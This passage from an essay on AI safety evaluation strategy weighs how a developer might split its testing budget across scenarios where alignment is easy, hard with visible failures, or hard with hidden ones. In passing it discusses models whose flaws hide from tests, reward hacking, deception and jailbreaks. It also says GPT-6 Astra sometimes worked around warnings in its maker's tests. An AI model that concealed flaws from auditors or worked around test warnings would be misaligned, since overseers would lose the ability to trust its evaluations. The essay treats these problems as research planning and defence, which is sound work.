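Clean results are a reason to spend less on ordinary behavior tests and slightly more on checking whether those tests can be trusted. A developer that cut its whole propensity budget equally would also cut these checks, which have become more valuable. The large shift in effort after failed tests is harder to carry out, because a company can't quickly turn economists into alignment testers or stop a school trial halfway without wasting it. harrymayne1 expects any rebalancing between threats to be slow once one of them has been funded, and thinks dramatic demonstrations of scheming are unlikely to bring more money to work on societal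 impacts.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, raises a more basic objection, which is that estimates of AI risk lack the foundations that make other probabilities useful. Insurers can count past car accidents and poker players know the deck, but nobody has a comparable record or a precise model for advanced AI. Personal estimates therefore vary, often by orders of magnitude. The essay recommends policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, even if their main assumptions prove wrong.

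This objection is a strong reason not to defend 35.5 percent over 34, but a weaker reason not to use the model to find out which disagreements matter. In these examples, one disputed weight mattered about as much as a large difference in beliefs about alignment, so debating the weights may be more productive than refining the probabilities.

### Choices that hold across the cases

Part of the budget stays the same whatever probabilities a developer assigns to the three cases. The lowest weights across those cases are 30 for capability, 20 for propensity and 10 for field measurement. Each target's share is an average of its weights in the three cases, so it can't fall below the lowest of them. A developer that accepts these weights can therefore commit 60 percent of its budget without settling how hard alignment is, and argue only about the other 40. Different weights would change the 60 percent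 figure.

Checking tests against planted flaws deserves some funding in every case. If alignment is easy, good results on these checks let a developer trust its ordinary tests and spend less on them. If alignment is hard but failures are visible, the checks show which tests are reliable enough to guide repairs. If failures are hidden, the checks may be one of the few ways to discover that the ordinary tests don't work. Models with planted flaws can also help persuade other people. Hubinger argues that such model organisms are critical for showing the rest of the world that the hard problems are real.

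Finding out which case is true is also valuable, whatever the answer. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a project building AI with broadly human-level abilities make this a central priority, track it with clear metrics, and consider halting if it is not on course to align its systems in time. The paper treats persistent problems with reward hacking, deception and jailbreaks as signs that alignment is hard, and fixes that keep working as models grow as signs that it is easy. But fixes could also appear to keep working if a model's flaws were hidden, so a project should choose metrics that would differ between the easy and hidden cases, such as how often its auditors catch planted flaws in successively larger models.

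Developers should also keep some tests out of training. *Ten Levels* warns that a technique too weak to align powerful AI can still make a system appear aligned, which conceals misbehavior and may speed up capabilities progress. These tests would catch some of those failures, and developers would lose little by holding them out if alignment turns out to be easy.

*Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* argues that if company leaders refuse to deploy AI while they can see an unsolved problem, solving the visible problems brings deployment forward while the hidden ones remain. Ordinary propensity work could therefore be harmful when some problems are hidden. The argument is weaker where leaders deploy anyway. OpenAI, for example, launched GPT-6 Astra even though the model still sometimes worked around warnings in the company's tests. Delaying repairs to keep leaders worried would also leave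 present users exposed to known faults, so the better response is to make hidden problems more visible.

Several inexpensive field measures are useful in all three cases. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends early warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful events, protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for researchers. It also notes how little is known about how criminals and other hostile groups actually use AI. Existing incident databases draw on news reports, so they mostly contain what journalists chose to cover. Research on attackers would help estimate misuse if alignment is easy, and if alignment is hard it would help investigators distinguish attacks by people from those an AI system started on its own.

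Finally, a developer can leave some of the disputed 40 percent unspent at the start of the year. It might hold back a quarter of that money, or 10 percent of the whole budget, and agree in advance to spend it on repairs if testing finds a serious failure, or on checking the audit if the audit is clean. Waiting can cause problems, especially for trials that need to recruit people early, so the reserve should come mainly from work that can start within days, such as automated behavior tests.
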